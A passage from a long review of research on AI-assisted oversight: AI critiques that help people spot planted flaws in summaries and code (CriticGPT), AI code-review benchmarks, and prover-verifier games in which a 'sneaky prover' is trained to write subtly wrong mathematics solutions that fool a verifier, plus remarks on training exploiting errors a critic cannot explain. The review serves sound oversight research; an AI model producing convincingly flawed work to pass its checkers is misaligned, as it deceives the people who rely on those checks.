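The omission can reverse a ranking of reviewers. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a later test of AI reviewers, gave twelve models 114 pairs of modules written in a language for designing digital circuits. Each pair contained a correct and a buggy implementation of the same specification, and the models saw one module at a time. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the buggy modules, while Claude Haiku 5.5, without extended thinking, missed 3.5%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct modules, against 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5. A test with only buggy modules would have favoured GPT-4.1. No person checked these models' complaints, so we cannot infer from their error rates how many false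 alarms the judges in OpenAI's experiment raised.

### Credit for an adopted critique

Most of the critiques that assisted judges submitted began as model critiques. The judges edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used and submitted the rest unchanged, so it is unclear whether they detected the flaws themselves or passed on what the model had found.

For oversight, passing on a critique can be enough if the person has checked it, as Ben did in the driving-times example. But the button records the same action whether a judge has gone back to the text or only finds the critique plausible.

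Some evidence suggests that judges were selective. They could see up to eight critiques but submitted only about 1.35 per answer, including any they wrote themselves, so they must have turned down most of what they saw. They also did not just follow the model's ranking, since the published samples include a used critique with a helpfulness score of 0.04 and others with scores above 0.8. The writers accepted almost the same share of critiques from both groups, but that share mixes the critiques that assisted judges adopted with those they wrote, so it does not measure how carefully they checked the adopted ones.

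An AI-alone baseline would help show what the people contributed. This is the share of misleading answers for which at least one of the eight critiques named the planted flaw. If that share were 60%, for example, judges who found 45% would have rejected some correct critiques, although they might also have filtered out many bad ones for the developer. If it were below 45%, the judges must have found some flaws the model missed. Saunders and colleagues released the critiques they showed, the ones judges used and the intended critiques, so other researchers can make this comparison.

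Deciding whether a critique matches the planted flaw also takes judgment. One writer removed the fact that a convert to Judaism had violated religious rules by wearing trousers and leaving her hair uncovered. The assisted judge adopted a critique that first disputed a different sentence and then mentioned the trousers and hair as a correction. The unassisted judge wrote vaguely that the answer could say more about things "such as hair". A strict scorer might credit neither judge, and a generous one might credit both. Models tend to write specific sentences, which could earn them credit that an equally perceptive person would lose through vague wording.

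### The abandoned comparison task

The researchers had first tried to measure whether critiques helped people compare answers. They hoped to use the combined opinion of five unassisted people as the correct answer and to show that one person with critiques agreed with it more often than one person without. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement. Critiques written by the model made comparisons faster, but the gain in accuracy was small and within the noise. The researchers gave up on this task because detecting an effect would have required much more labelling.

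The answer key was another weakness. A majority vote among five people corrects one person's careless mistake, but all five may overlook the same well-hidden flaw. An assisted judge who noticed the flaw would then be marked wrong for disagreeing with the majority. Planted flaws avoid this problem because the answer key doesn't depend on people finding them.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work with the OpenAI team, discussed this choice in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a post about the paper. He thought the clearest test would have been to measure whether critiques made people's evaluations faster and more accurate, as judged by others who had read the text carefully. He believed the effects were too small to measure this way without a huge amount of human time, and he considered the deliberately misleading summaries the cleanest test the team had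 managed. He expected critiques to help with natural flaws in model-written summaries too, where the benefit is much harder to measure.

Christiano called the work a "promising sign of life" and probably the best published example of AI helping people to evaluate AI output in a realistic domain. He did not think it yet showed convincingly that the approach would work for alignment in practice. He thought the help seemed only slightly useful, and he was not fully satisfied with how the experiment controlled for time. Both groups spent similar amounts of time, but they chose when to stop, so we don't know how many more flaws the unassisted judges would have found if they had kept reading.

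The task was not intellectually difficult. In its summary of the research, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI acknowledged that people understand summarisation well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Yet unassisted judges missed 73% of the planted flaws. A likely reason is that they did not read everything. At an ordinary reading speed, a passage of 1,500 to 2,900 words takes about 6 to 12 minutes to read once, and the instructions encouraged judges to read selectively. With a critique pointing out that the soldiers took the father and not the mother, a judge knows which fact to look up, and almost anyone can then confirm it.

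The model also had no special expertise. It had learned to write critiques by imitating contractors from the same pool as the judges, and people still wrote more helpful critiques than it did. The result therefore supports the fairly modest claim that a model can direct a hurried reader's attention to errors the reader can understand. The researchers recommended moving to harder tasks with more objective answers, such as coding and mathematics. OpenAI later did so with CriticGPT, which critiques code and is the subject of *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

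### The gap between discrimination and critique

A critique can help a judge only if the model puts the problem into words. The same model could answer the simpler question of whether an answer contained any flaw. The researchers suspected that its yes-or-no answers would contain information that its critiques did not. They called this difference the critique-discrimination gap and designed a way to measure it.

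The researchers took two answers by the same model to the same question and used two methods to choose the better one. In the first, discrimination, they chose the answer that the model considered less likely to be flawed. In the second, critique, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the problem was, and the researchers chose the answer with the less serious problem. They then compared the quality of the answers chosen by each method. If discrimination selects better answers than critique does, the model can recognise some difference in quality that it fails to explain.

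One of their measures was how often the selected answer beats an answer drawn at random from the same *N* candidates. Even perfect selection has a ceiling:

highest possible win rate = 1 − 1 / (2*N*)

With two candidates, the random draw is the selected answer itself half of the time, which counts as a tie and is worth half a win. A perfect selector wins all the other comparisons, for a total of 75%. Guessing gives 50%, so only 25 points separate no ability from perfect ability, and small gaps are hard to measure.

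For summaries, discrimination worked better than critique. Both abilities improved with scale, but the gap between them stayed about the same. On artificial tasks whose answers a program could check, discrimination also worked better for a type of logic puzzle, but critique worked better for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions. Critique can do better in this test because the person or program checking it rejects the model's guess at a flaw that isn't there, whereas nothing corrects a mistaken yes-or-no answer.

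A positive gap does not prove that the model had identified a specific error and failed to report it. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that a discriminator might recognise a contractor's writing style and predict flaws because that contractor's answers tend to have them. That would improve its choices without producing a criticism useful to a judge. For summaries, they also relied on people to rate the selected answers, and the main experiment had shown that people overlook many flaws.

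The team used the misleading answers to test its largest model without relying on people to find the flaws. It measured how often the model picked the honest answer over the misleading one. The model did better when it picked by the yes-or-no question than when it generated critiques and relied on the one with the highest helpfulness score. Generating more critiques narrowed the gap, but the benefit seemed to level off before the gap closed. The researchers cautioned that the helpfulness score may have favoured trivial complaints over serious ones.

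Training could undermine oversight by exploiting the gap between the flaws a critic can detect and those it can explain. If developers reward a model whenever an assisted judge finds no flaw, the model can earn the reward with errors that its critic cannot explain, even if the critic assigns those answers a high probability of being flawed. The increase in detection from critiques does not measure how many such errors remain.

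The 2022 measurements come from models trained on human examples without reinforcement learning, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gap today. More recent tests check whether a model that correctly rejects an answer also gives the right explanation. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven model configurations to check 888 AI-written proofs that experts had annotated. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its score fell to 55.1% when its explanation also had to agree with the experts' analysis. The average drop was 12.3 points. Some of the rejections without a correct explanation may reflect errors that the model recognised but could not describe, while others may have been right by luck. In Mahmud's test of circuit designs, by contrast, 94% of correct rejections named the real defect.

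Developers now also train critics on the quality of their explanations. *Critique-RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make a critic better at telling good answers from bad and its feedback more useful. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that checks mathematical proofs. A second check on the model's critiques substantially reduced the number of nonexistent problems it reported.

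## Bugs inserted into ChatGPT's code

In June 2024, OpenAI published a larger test of the same idea on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a critic called CriticGPT to review Python code that ChatGPT had written. People who used it overlooked fewer serious problems than people who worked alone. But in a separate trial, critiques from an early version made no significant difference to how often people correctly picked the working program out of a pair.

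The questions and answers came from OpenAI's training data for ChatGPT, and the reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for that training. The researchers kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python and took the largest code block from each. CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, quotes passages from this code and comments on each.

In one published sample, a user asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path begins with those characters, but so do the paths of files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT quoted the line and explained that similarly named folders would get past the check. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, though the user may well have wanted that. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated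 the severity of its other criticisms of this code.

### How contractors tampered with the code

OpenAI calls planting a flaw "tampering". A contractor starts with a real question and ChatGPT's code. In the paper's example, the user wants a Python function that makes a list of *n* lists, and ChatGPT's code creates a new empty list *n* times. The contractor replaces this with `[[]] * n`, which looks like a shorter way to do the same thing and prints the same result. But the new code creates only one list and refers to it *n* times, so if the user adds an item to the first list, the item appears in all of them.

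The contractor then describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. In this case, they explain that the expression creates multiple references to the same list, so changing one changes them all. This description later serves as the answer key.

Before submitting the bug, the contractor checked it against an AI critic and tried a trickier one if the critic found it too easily. The rule was that the critic should miss the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not enforce this strictly. This rule is lenient, because a critic that catches a particular bug 80% of the time has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of missing it at least once in three independent attempts. The collection can therefore contain many bugs that the critic usually finds. Even so, the researchers report that the check made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics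 and for themselves.

Leike had suggested discarding flaws that trial readers find, but this check discards flaws that an AI critic finds. If the check disadvantages either side when researchers compare critics with people, it disadvantages the critics. It can also distort comparisons between critics. OpenAI changed the critic available to contractors twice, so much of the collection consists of bugs that ChatGPT had missed at least once, which makes ChatGPT look worse at finding bugs than it is.

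OpenAI also used the inserted bugs to train CriticGPT. After altering an answer, the contractor ranked four critiques of it, three written by models and one assembled from the contractor's own notes. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Knowing one real bug made the ranking easier, because a contractor who reads an obscure complaint about unfamiliar code may not be able to tell whether it is correct. When two contractors rated the same critique, they agreed more often on whether it named the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained false claims. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in OpenAI's automated tests.

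The training improved the critic's performance on held-out bugs of the same kind. McAleese and colleagues estimate that without this training, OpenAI would have needed about 30 times as much computing power for the model's original training to achieve the same improvement. In his July 2024 talk, Leike called the shared origin of the training and test bugs an important caveat, since one would expect a critic to do well on the kind of bug it was trained to find.

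### Could a classifier recognise altered code?

Inserting a bug can leave clues unrelated to the bug itself, such as a variable name in a different style from the rest. To look for such clues, the researchers trained models to predict whether a piece of code contains an inserted bug. The test was balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Small models did poorly, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size.

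A small model should have been able to detect the bugs from crude traces of editing, so the collection probably doesn't contain many such traces. The test cannot rule out subtler ones, because a large classifier might succeed either by understanding the bug or by recognising the edit. This matters less for the critics, which had to describe the bug to get credit.

The classifier results also complicate the earlier finding that models were better at recognising bad summaries than at criticising them. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier did not draw out all of the model's knowledge of a program's faults.

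### People, critics and teams

The unassisted reviewers had much better conditions than the judges who skimmed summaries in 2022. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could decline a task but did so only 4% of the time, typically because the question was not in English or the task was broken.

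Assisted reviewers started with a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often left these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often rewrote them or added their own. As with the summaries, an unchanged comment does not show whether the reviewer had verified it. Other contractors then rated the finished critiques. They could see the description of the known bug but did not know who or what had written each critique.

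Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than unassisted people. McAleese and colleagues show the rates as bars without printed values, so the figures are approximate. In another of their charts, the critics they compared had rates of roughly 70% to 80%. They say that some people could surely beat these models, but that their contractors were representative of those who rated ChatGPT's answers.

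People did worse than the critic mainly because they made fewer comments, according to an analysis of their critiques. The next most important reason was gaps in knowledge, for example about a particular Python library, followed by the difficulty of the bugs. This order suggests that much of the critic's advantage came from persistence. A reviewer who lists more possible problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include problems that don't exist.

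The main measure for teams of a person and CriticGPT was how often their critiques were comprehensive, meaning that they left out no clear and severe problem. Teams wrote comprehensive critiques far more often than people alone, on both inserted and natural bugs, and about as often as CriticGPT alone. Raters who can see the description of a severe inserted bug should rarely call a critique comprehensive if it omits that bug, so the measure is a reasonable substitute for a detection rate. The researchers also report that teams and critic models caught similar numbers of bugs.

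People working alone made the fewest false and trivial complaints, followed by teams, CriticGPT and then ChatGPT. CriticGPT made such complaints much more often than people did. So the critic helped people find more bugs, while people removed some of the critic's mistakes. Compared with CriticGPT alone, teams were more accurate but didn't find more bugs. Since teams made more false complaints than unassisted people, the reviewers must have let some of the critic's errors through. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing problems that the model has invented.

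The researchers could also adjust how much CriticGPT complained. For each answer, a search procedure produced 28 critiques and selected the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + *w* × number of quoted passages

With a larger *w*, the procedure favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but contain more false claims. The standard version quoted four passages on average. On natural bugs, teams achieved a better combination of thoroughness and accuracy than CriticGPT did at any setting of *w*. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting.

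All the code in these comparisons contained a known bug. The results therefore show how often a critique of buggy code includes a false complaint, but not how often an assisted reviewer would reject sound code. d′ cannot be calculated without this false-alarm rate, which the 2022 experiment also lacked.

### Inserted bugs and bugs people had detected

The natural bugs, which the researchers called "human-detected bugs", came from ChatGPT's ordinary training data. The researchers selected coding answers that a rater had scored low and in which the rater had pointed out a clear problem. This set is biased too, because it includes only errors that someone had already noticed.

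As expected, the detected bugs were easier. Unassisted people wrote comprehensive critiques of them more often than of the inserted bugs. Raters also judged the inserted bugs more severe on average. Neither set contains natural bugs that every reviewer missed, so the results cannot establish how well assistance works on such bugs.

The two sets also gave different results when contractors said which critique they preferred overall. On inserted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On detected bugs, the figures were lower:

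| Comparison on human-detected bugs | First preferred | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a person | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% |
| Person with CriticGPT over a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6% to 65.8% |

The intervals look narrow because they are 69% intervals. The usual 95% intervals would be nearly twice as wide. For the second row, that would be roughly 56% to 65%, which still excludes an even split. These figures measure how often contractors preferred a critique, not how often it found the bug, and a contractor might also prefer a critique because it was shorter or clearer. OpenAI's announcement described the second result as people with CriticGPT "outperforming" those without it 60% of the time, which is easy to misread as referring to bugs found.

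CriticGPT's smaller lead on natural bugs is probably related to its training. McAleese and colleagues found that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Without the search procedure, it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on detected bugs, although its criticisms were more precise.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on answers that one contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison cannot separate any help the critiques gave contractors from the critic's selection of answers that may have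 been worse to begin with. There was also no answer key, so some contractors may have lowered a rating because of a convincing but false complaint. Still, the critic pointed contractors to hundreds of answers that they considered worth marking down.

### Choosing between a passing and a failing program

RLHF training often depends on people's choices between two answers, so the researchers also tested whether critiques improved such choices. They used difficult programming-competition problems with test suites that show whether a solution works. They sampled many solutions from GPT-4 and assembled pairs in which one program passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which program had passed. They could not run the code, and those with help received one critique of each program.

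People chose correctly less often as the problems became harder, so there was plenty of room for help on the harder ones. Average accuracy was slightly higher with the critic, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leike described the result to his audience as "a resounding 'maybe'", and the paper calls the results "broadly negative".

This result is compatible with the one on inserted bugs because the two tests measure different things. In the inserted-bug test, a critique succeeds if it names the bug, even if it also contains false complaints. When choosing between two programs, the judge also reads a critique of the working program, and a convincing false complaint in that critique can cancel out a correct complaint about the other program.

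A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a judge cannot check any complaint and believes all of them. The critic describes a serious bug in the failing program with probability *p* and invents one in the passing program with probability *f*. The judge chooses the program without a complaint, or guesses if both or neither has one. The expected accuracy is then

½ + ½ × (*p* − *f*)

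If the critic finds 75% of the bugs (*p*) and *f* is 65%, the judge is right only 55% of the time. Real judges should do better because they can reject some false complaints. But the contractors in this trial had less than half the earlier reviewers' typical time and could not run the program to test a complaint.

The bugs also differed in origin. Contractors inserted errors that they understood well enough to create and explain, while the failing programs were GPT-4's own attempts at problems near the limit of its ability. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic could not spot the bugs in these programs because computing power was used unequally, with many samples taken to find solutions but only one for each critique. This fits Leike's earlier advice that the model that writes the flaws should be about as strong as the assistant, since a model with many attempts at a problem is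 in effect stronger than a critic with one.

The trial used an early version of the critic, without the search procedure that made later critiques more thorough, so it provides little evidence of how the final CriticGPT would have performed. Leike hoped that repeating the trial with a better model would show a stronger effect.

For now, the 2024 evidence shows that a critic helps people describe more of the bugs in ordinary code, but not that it helps them choose the better of two difficult programs. The researchers assumed that finding more problems leads to better training data and ultimately better models, but they noted that this could fail if critics add consistent biases of their own to people's ratings.

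### An independent experiment with developers

Researchers outside OpenAI found a smaller benefit in another experiment with planted flaws. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) inserted 48 problems into 12 short Java or Python programs. Twenty-nine developers carried out 72 reviews, a third without help, a third with a review by GPT-4, and a third with a supposedly automatic review that in fact listed every inserted problem.

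Developers who started from GPT-4's review found more low-severity problems than those working alone, but not more high-severity ones. They kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 had reported and looked mainly at the lines it had mentioned, while developers working alone commented on a much wider range of the code. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the program.

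Several things may explain why the help made less difference here than at OpenAI. GPT-4 was given only a one-sentence request for a detailed review, whereas CriticGPT had been specially trained. Only about 14 of the 48 problems were errors in what a program did, and the rest concerned matters such as structure, documentation and efficiency. With 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate increase in the number of serious problems found.

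The developers focused on lines that GPT-4 had mentioned, and the same tendency may help explain why OpenAI's teams of reviewers and CriticGPT found no more bugs than CriticGPT alone. OpenAI's reviewers also started with the AI's comments and seldom added to them. People who review the code before seeing the critique might find more of the bugs it missed, but neither experiment tested this order.

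### What AI reviewers catch alone

OpenAI later trained a separate AI code reviewer for working programmers, both its own and those outside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wrote that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, where earlier tools usually saw only the lines that had changed. OpenAI deliberately accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. By the team's reckoning, the expected value of a comment is

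P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, but the figure doesn't cover bugs the reviewer missed.

More recent studies measure those misses by going back to code whose bugs are now known, which gives an AI-alone baseline that any assisted reviewer should beat. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. They gave AI reviewers the pull request (a change proposed for review before it joins the codebase) that had introduced each bug. The best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Opus 5, identified the known bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. The figure for Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, was 47.7%.

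Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went in, but only 64.2% of those that people discovered afterwards. The lower figure is in some ways more impressive, because the original human reviewers had missed those bugs. Results were up to 25.5% worse on code from two large private repositories, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the wider project. The study did not measure false alarms, and a reviewer with five comments has several chances to name the right bug.

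Figures are much lower on other benchmarks. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best systems found about a third of 174 known bugs. They used older models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and the simplest set-up gave the model only the changed lines in a single request. Letting a model criticise and revise its own review helped in every case. 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the bugs, so a developer could not have judged from the comments how much it missed.

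AI reviewers also tend to notice different things from people. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI reviewers found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT found only 10% of the quality problems that people had reported in 240 pull requests, but about 40% of its additional comments pointed to meaningful problems. In principle, people and AI could find more together than either does alone, as long as people keep looking for themselves.

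*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a test closer to OpenAI's passing and failing programs. It used 90 pieces of code by AI agents that had passed a benchmark's original tests. According to stricter tests and a later check of the labels, 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The AI reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. At its high effort setting, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong programs and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones, which gives a detection rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 6%, or a d′ of about 1.7 under the standard model. At low effort, it accepted 37 of the wrong programs.

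The reviewer may have been right to accept some of the 55 wrong programs, because for 32 of them the user's request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Opus 5.5 itself made these judgements, and no person confirmed them. Opus 5.5 also seemed to remember the official solution in many cases, and it accepted wrong programs more often when it relied on that memory (71% against 46%).

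The kind of bug also matters a lot. Zietsman (2026) planted single bugs in short Python functions and ran each AI reviewer on each function five times. Anthropic's Claude caught all five textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step too early, on every run. It did much worse on code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. Claude always missed the use of a wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known values, and none of the four reviewers tested caught a breach of a rule for ordering medical diagnosis codes. When Zietsman swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft, Claude gave the swapped figures as the official rule in all five runs and declared the code correct. The study used only 15 functions, and Zietsman describes the results as directional. They suggest that a critic can be dependable on the bugs that contractors think to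 plant, yet offer no help or false reassurance when the program's correct behavior can't be determined from the code or the critic's training.

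## Wrong solutions written by a model trained to convince

The contractors who inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code tried to get each one past an AI critic. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, published by OpenAI in July 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues similarly trained a language model to write wrong solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model would accept as correct. They repeated the training as the smaller model got better at checking.

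They mainly wanted to make a strong model's solutions easier for people to check, a property they call legibility. Solutions are legible if people accept the correct ones and aren't fooled by similar-looking wrong ones.

### Two provers and a verifier

The design uses two models from the GPT-4 family, a prover and a verifier. The prover has two roles, each with its own instructions. As the helpful prover, which Leike calls the honest prover, it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convincing. As the sneaky prover, it earns rewards for solutions that are wrong and convincing, and its instructions are to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer but otherwise keep the explanation as coherent as possible. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Its original training used only about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

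The problems are grade-school word problems with known numerical answers, so a program can mark any solution right or wrong by checking its last line. The researchers used half of them to train the provers and the other half to train the verifier.

Each round starts with the verifier. It receives pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and learns to give the right one a higher score. In the first round, the wrong solutions are ordinary mistakes by the untrained prover. The researchers then train the prover by reinforcement learning. They assign it a role at random, have it write a batch of solutions to a problem, and subtract the batch's average score from the verifier's score for each solution. If V′ is the result, the reward is

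- V′ if V′ is above 0 and the final answer suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- −V′ if V′ is above 0 and the final answer does not suit the role
- −1 if V′ is 0 or below

In one of the problems, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is therefore 45. Suppose the prover wrote the same four solutions in either role and the verifier gave them these invented scores, which average 1:

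| Final answer | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward if sneaky | Reward if helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 36 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 45 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the sneaky role, only the convincing wrong answer of 75 gets a positive reward. The answer of 36 is also wrong, but it gets no credit for being wrong because the verifier did not rate it as convincing.

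After training the prover, the researchers add its new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models. Errors that worked in one round therefore tend to fail in the next, so the sneaky prover has to produce different ones.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritized whether a solution reached the right or wrong answer, as its role required, over how convincing it was. Training went worse, probably because the two roles developed different styles and the verifier could score solutions by style without learning what made them correct. They checked for style differences with a very small classifier, much as McAleese and colleagues had done with altered code. Under the main reward, the classifier could separate helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in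 the last round. Under the alternative reward, helpful and sneaky solutions stayed easy to separate.

### How the flaws changed

OpenAI's research summary *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives two sneaky solutions to the problem about Shawna's father. The round 1 solution correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then gives five times 9 as 36. The round 3 solution multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication in the round 3 solution is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the error.

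Another solution from round 3 calculates how much two flatmates each owe for paint. They have 1,150 square feet to cover, and a gallon covers 400. The solution calculates 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 and rounds this up to 4 gallons, which makes each share $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need only 3 gallons and owe $75 each. Not every late flaw was this subtle. A third solution from the same round, for example, puts the number of days in November at 11.

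GPT-4 rated short portions of the sneaky solutions for validity. The worst portion of each solution still scored very low on average, while the average over all portions rose from round to round. The errors became more local, and the reasoning around them became sounder. The sneaky prover also needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

The training worked only when the verifier was weaker than the prover, but not too weak. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced poor solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself. The researchers could not rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases.

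### Forty-five seconds per solution

In the main human trial, 75 contractors judged solutions to problems from a separate test set. They saw one solution at a time and had 45 seconds to mark it true or false, without a calculator or scratch paper. Half of the solutions they saw from each version of the model were wrong, and nobody told them whether their verdicts were right. The researchers left out four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments.

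As the rounds progressed, judges became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and needed less time to judge them correctly. The researchers also trained another prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Judges became slower and less accurate on these solutions, especially for problems the model could not solve reliably. According to OpenAI, judges made nearly twice as many errors on them as on less optimised ones.

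By the last round, the helpful prover's solutions were only as easy to judge as those the model had written before any of this training. The method made the model better at mathematics without the loss of clarity that came with training for correctness alone. Leike called the transfer of clarity from a small verifier to people the most surprising part of the work.

The evidence on the sneaky solutions is much weaker, because the main trial did not include them. The wrong solutions in that trial were natural mistakes by the helpful prover or the other models. Only an earlier pilot used sneaky solutions, with ten judges and a one-minute limit. Judges labelled a fairly high share of them correctly, but the share fell over successive rounds. The paper's abstract reports this fall without qualification. Its appendix explains that the judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice may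 have hidden some of the fall, or fatigue may have exaggerated it.

The same pilot included solutions by a prover rewarded only by the verifier's score. Over the rounds of training, the verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. A more robust verifier therefore does not guarantee solutions that people can judge more accurately.

### What the trial can show about detection

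Unlike participants in the experiments on summaries and code, people in this trial received no help, not even the verifier's scores, so the trial cannot show whether AI help improves detection. The researchers instead varied how they trained the model that wrote the answers. The results show that detection depends on how an answer is written as well as on who checks it, so a developer who trains a model only for correct answers may make its remaining errors harder to find.

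The time limit probably accounts for part of the difference. Leike explained that the team had to limit people to 45 seconds because the problems were so easy. In the paper's sample task, the question and solution together run to well over 200 words, which is more than most people read in that time. The team told judges in the instructions that they might not be able to read everything and should guess if necessary. A prover that writes longer solutions will do badly under these conditions even if its reasoning is sound. Most adults could solve these problems themselves with a few minutes and a pencil, unlike the tasks for which people will need better oversight.

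The answer key may also have counted some good judgments as errors. The contractors had to decide whether the whole solution was valid, but the marking program checked only the final answer. A contractor who rejected a muddled derivation with the right final answer would apparently have been marked wrong. This is most likely to have affected results for the prover trained only for correctness.

### A source of planted flaws

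A sneaky prover can keep the flaws in planted-flaw trials difficult because it can be trained against each new critic. With a fixed set of inserted bugs, the task gets easier as critics improve. The sneaky prover is an early version of the adversarial evaluation that Leike recommended, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that its solutions could help train critics.

But the sneaky prover writes a whole new solution instead of altering an existing one, and researchers know only that the final answer is wrong, not where the error is. They could ask judges whether the solution is correct, but could not check whether a judge had found the flaw without first finding it themselves. Unlike planting flaws by hand, the method also needs a known answer to every training problem.

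*SPC* (2025) describes a method that does record the error's location. A "sneaky generator" replaces one step of a correct solution with a wrong one. To confirm that the new step is an error, the researchers have a model finish the solution many times from each version of the step. They keep the pair if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the correct answer and none from the altered step do. This test favours errors that consistently lead to a wrong answer, because it discards those that the model sometimes corrects. The researchers used the pairs to train an AI critic, not to test people.

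### The cost in accuracy

The model trained for legibility was less accurate at mathematics than the one trained only for correctness. According to OpenAI's summary, legibility training achieved half the improvement that correctness training did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the legible model's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the other.

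Leike thought the team's "obvious mistake" was to make the model think in the same text that the verifier had to check. The model could instead work on a problem privately and then write out a clear solution. Kim and Lee tested this idea with two models, a solver trained only for correctness and a translator that rewrites the solver's work so that it is easy to check. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. An ordinary prover trained by a method similar to OpenAI's reached 22.3%.

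This result suggests that the drawback is avoidable, but the models were small and old (the solver was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2). Kim and Lee also acknowledge that their ordinary prover may have done badly because it could not reason before writing its solution. They ran no trial with people, so it is unclear whether people would find the translated solutions easier to check.

Other recent studies of legibility also use models as readers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how well a weaker model can continue a stronger model's unfinished reasoning. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for correctness alone again produced the least legible reasoning, but an AI grader assigned the scores.

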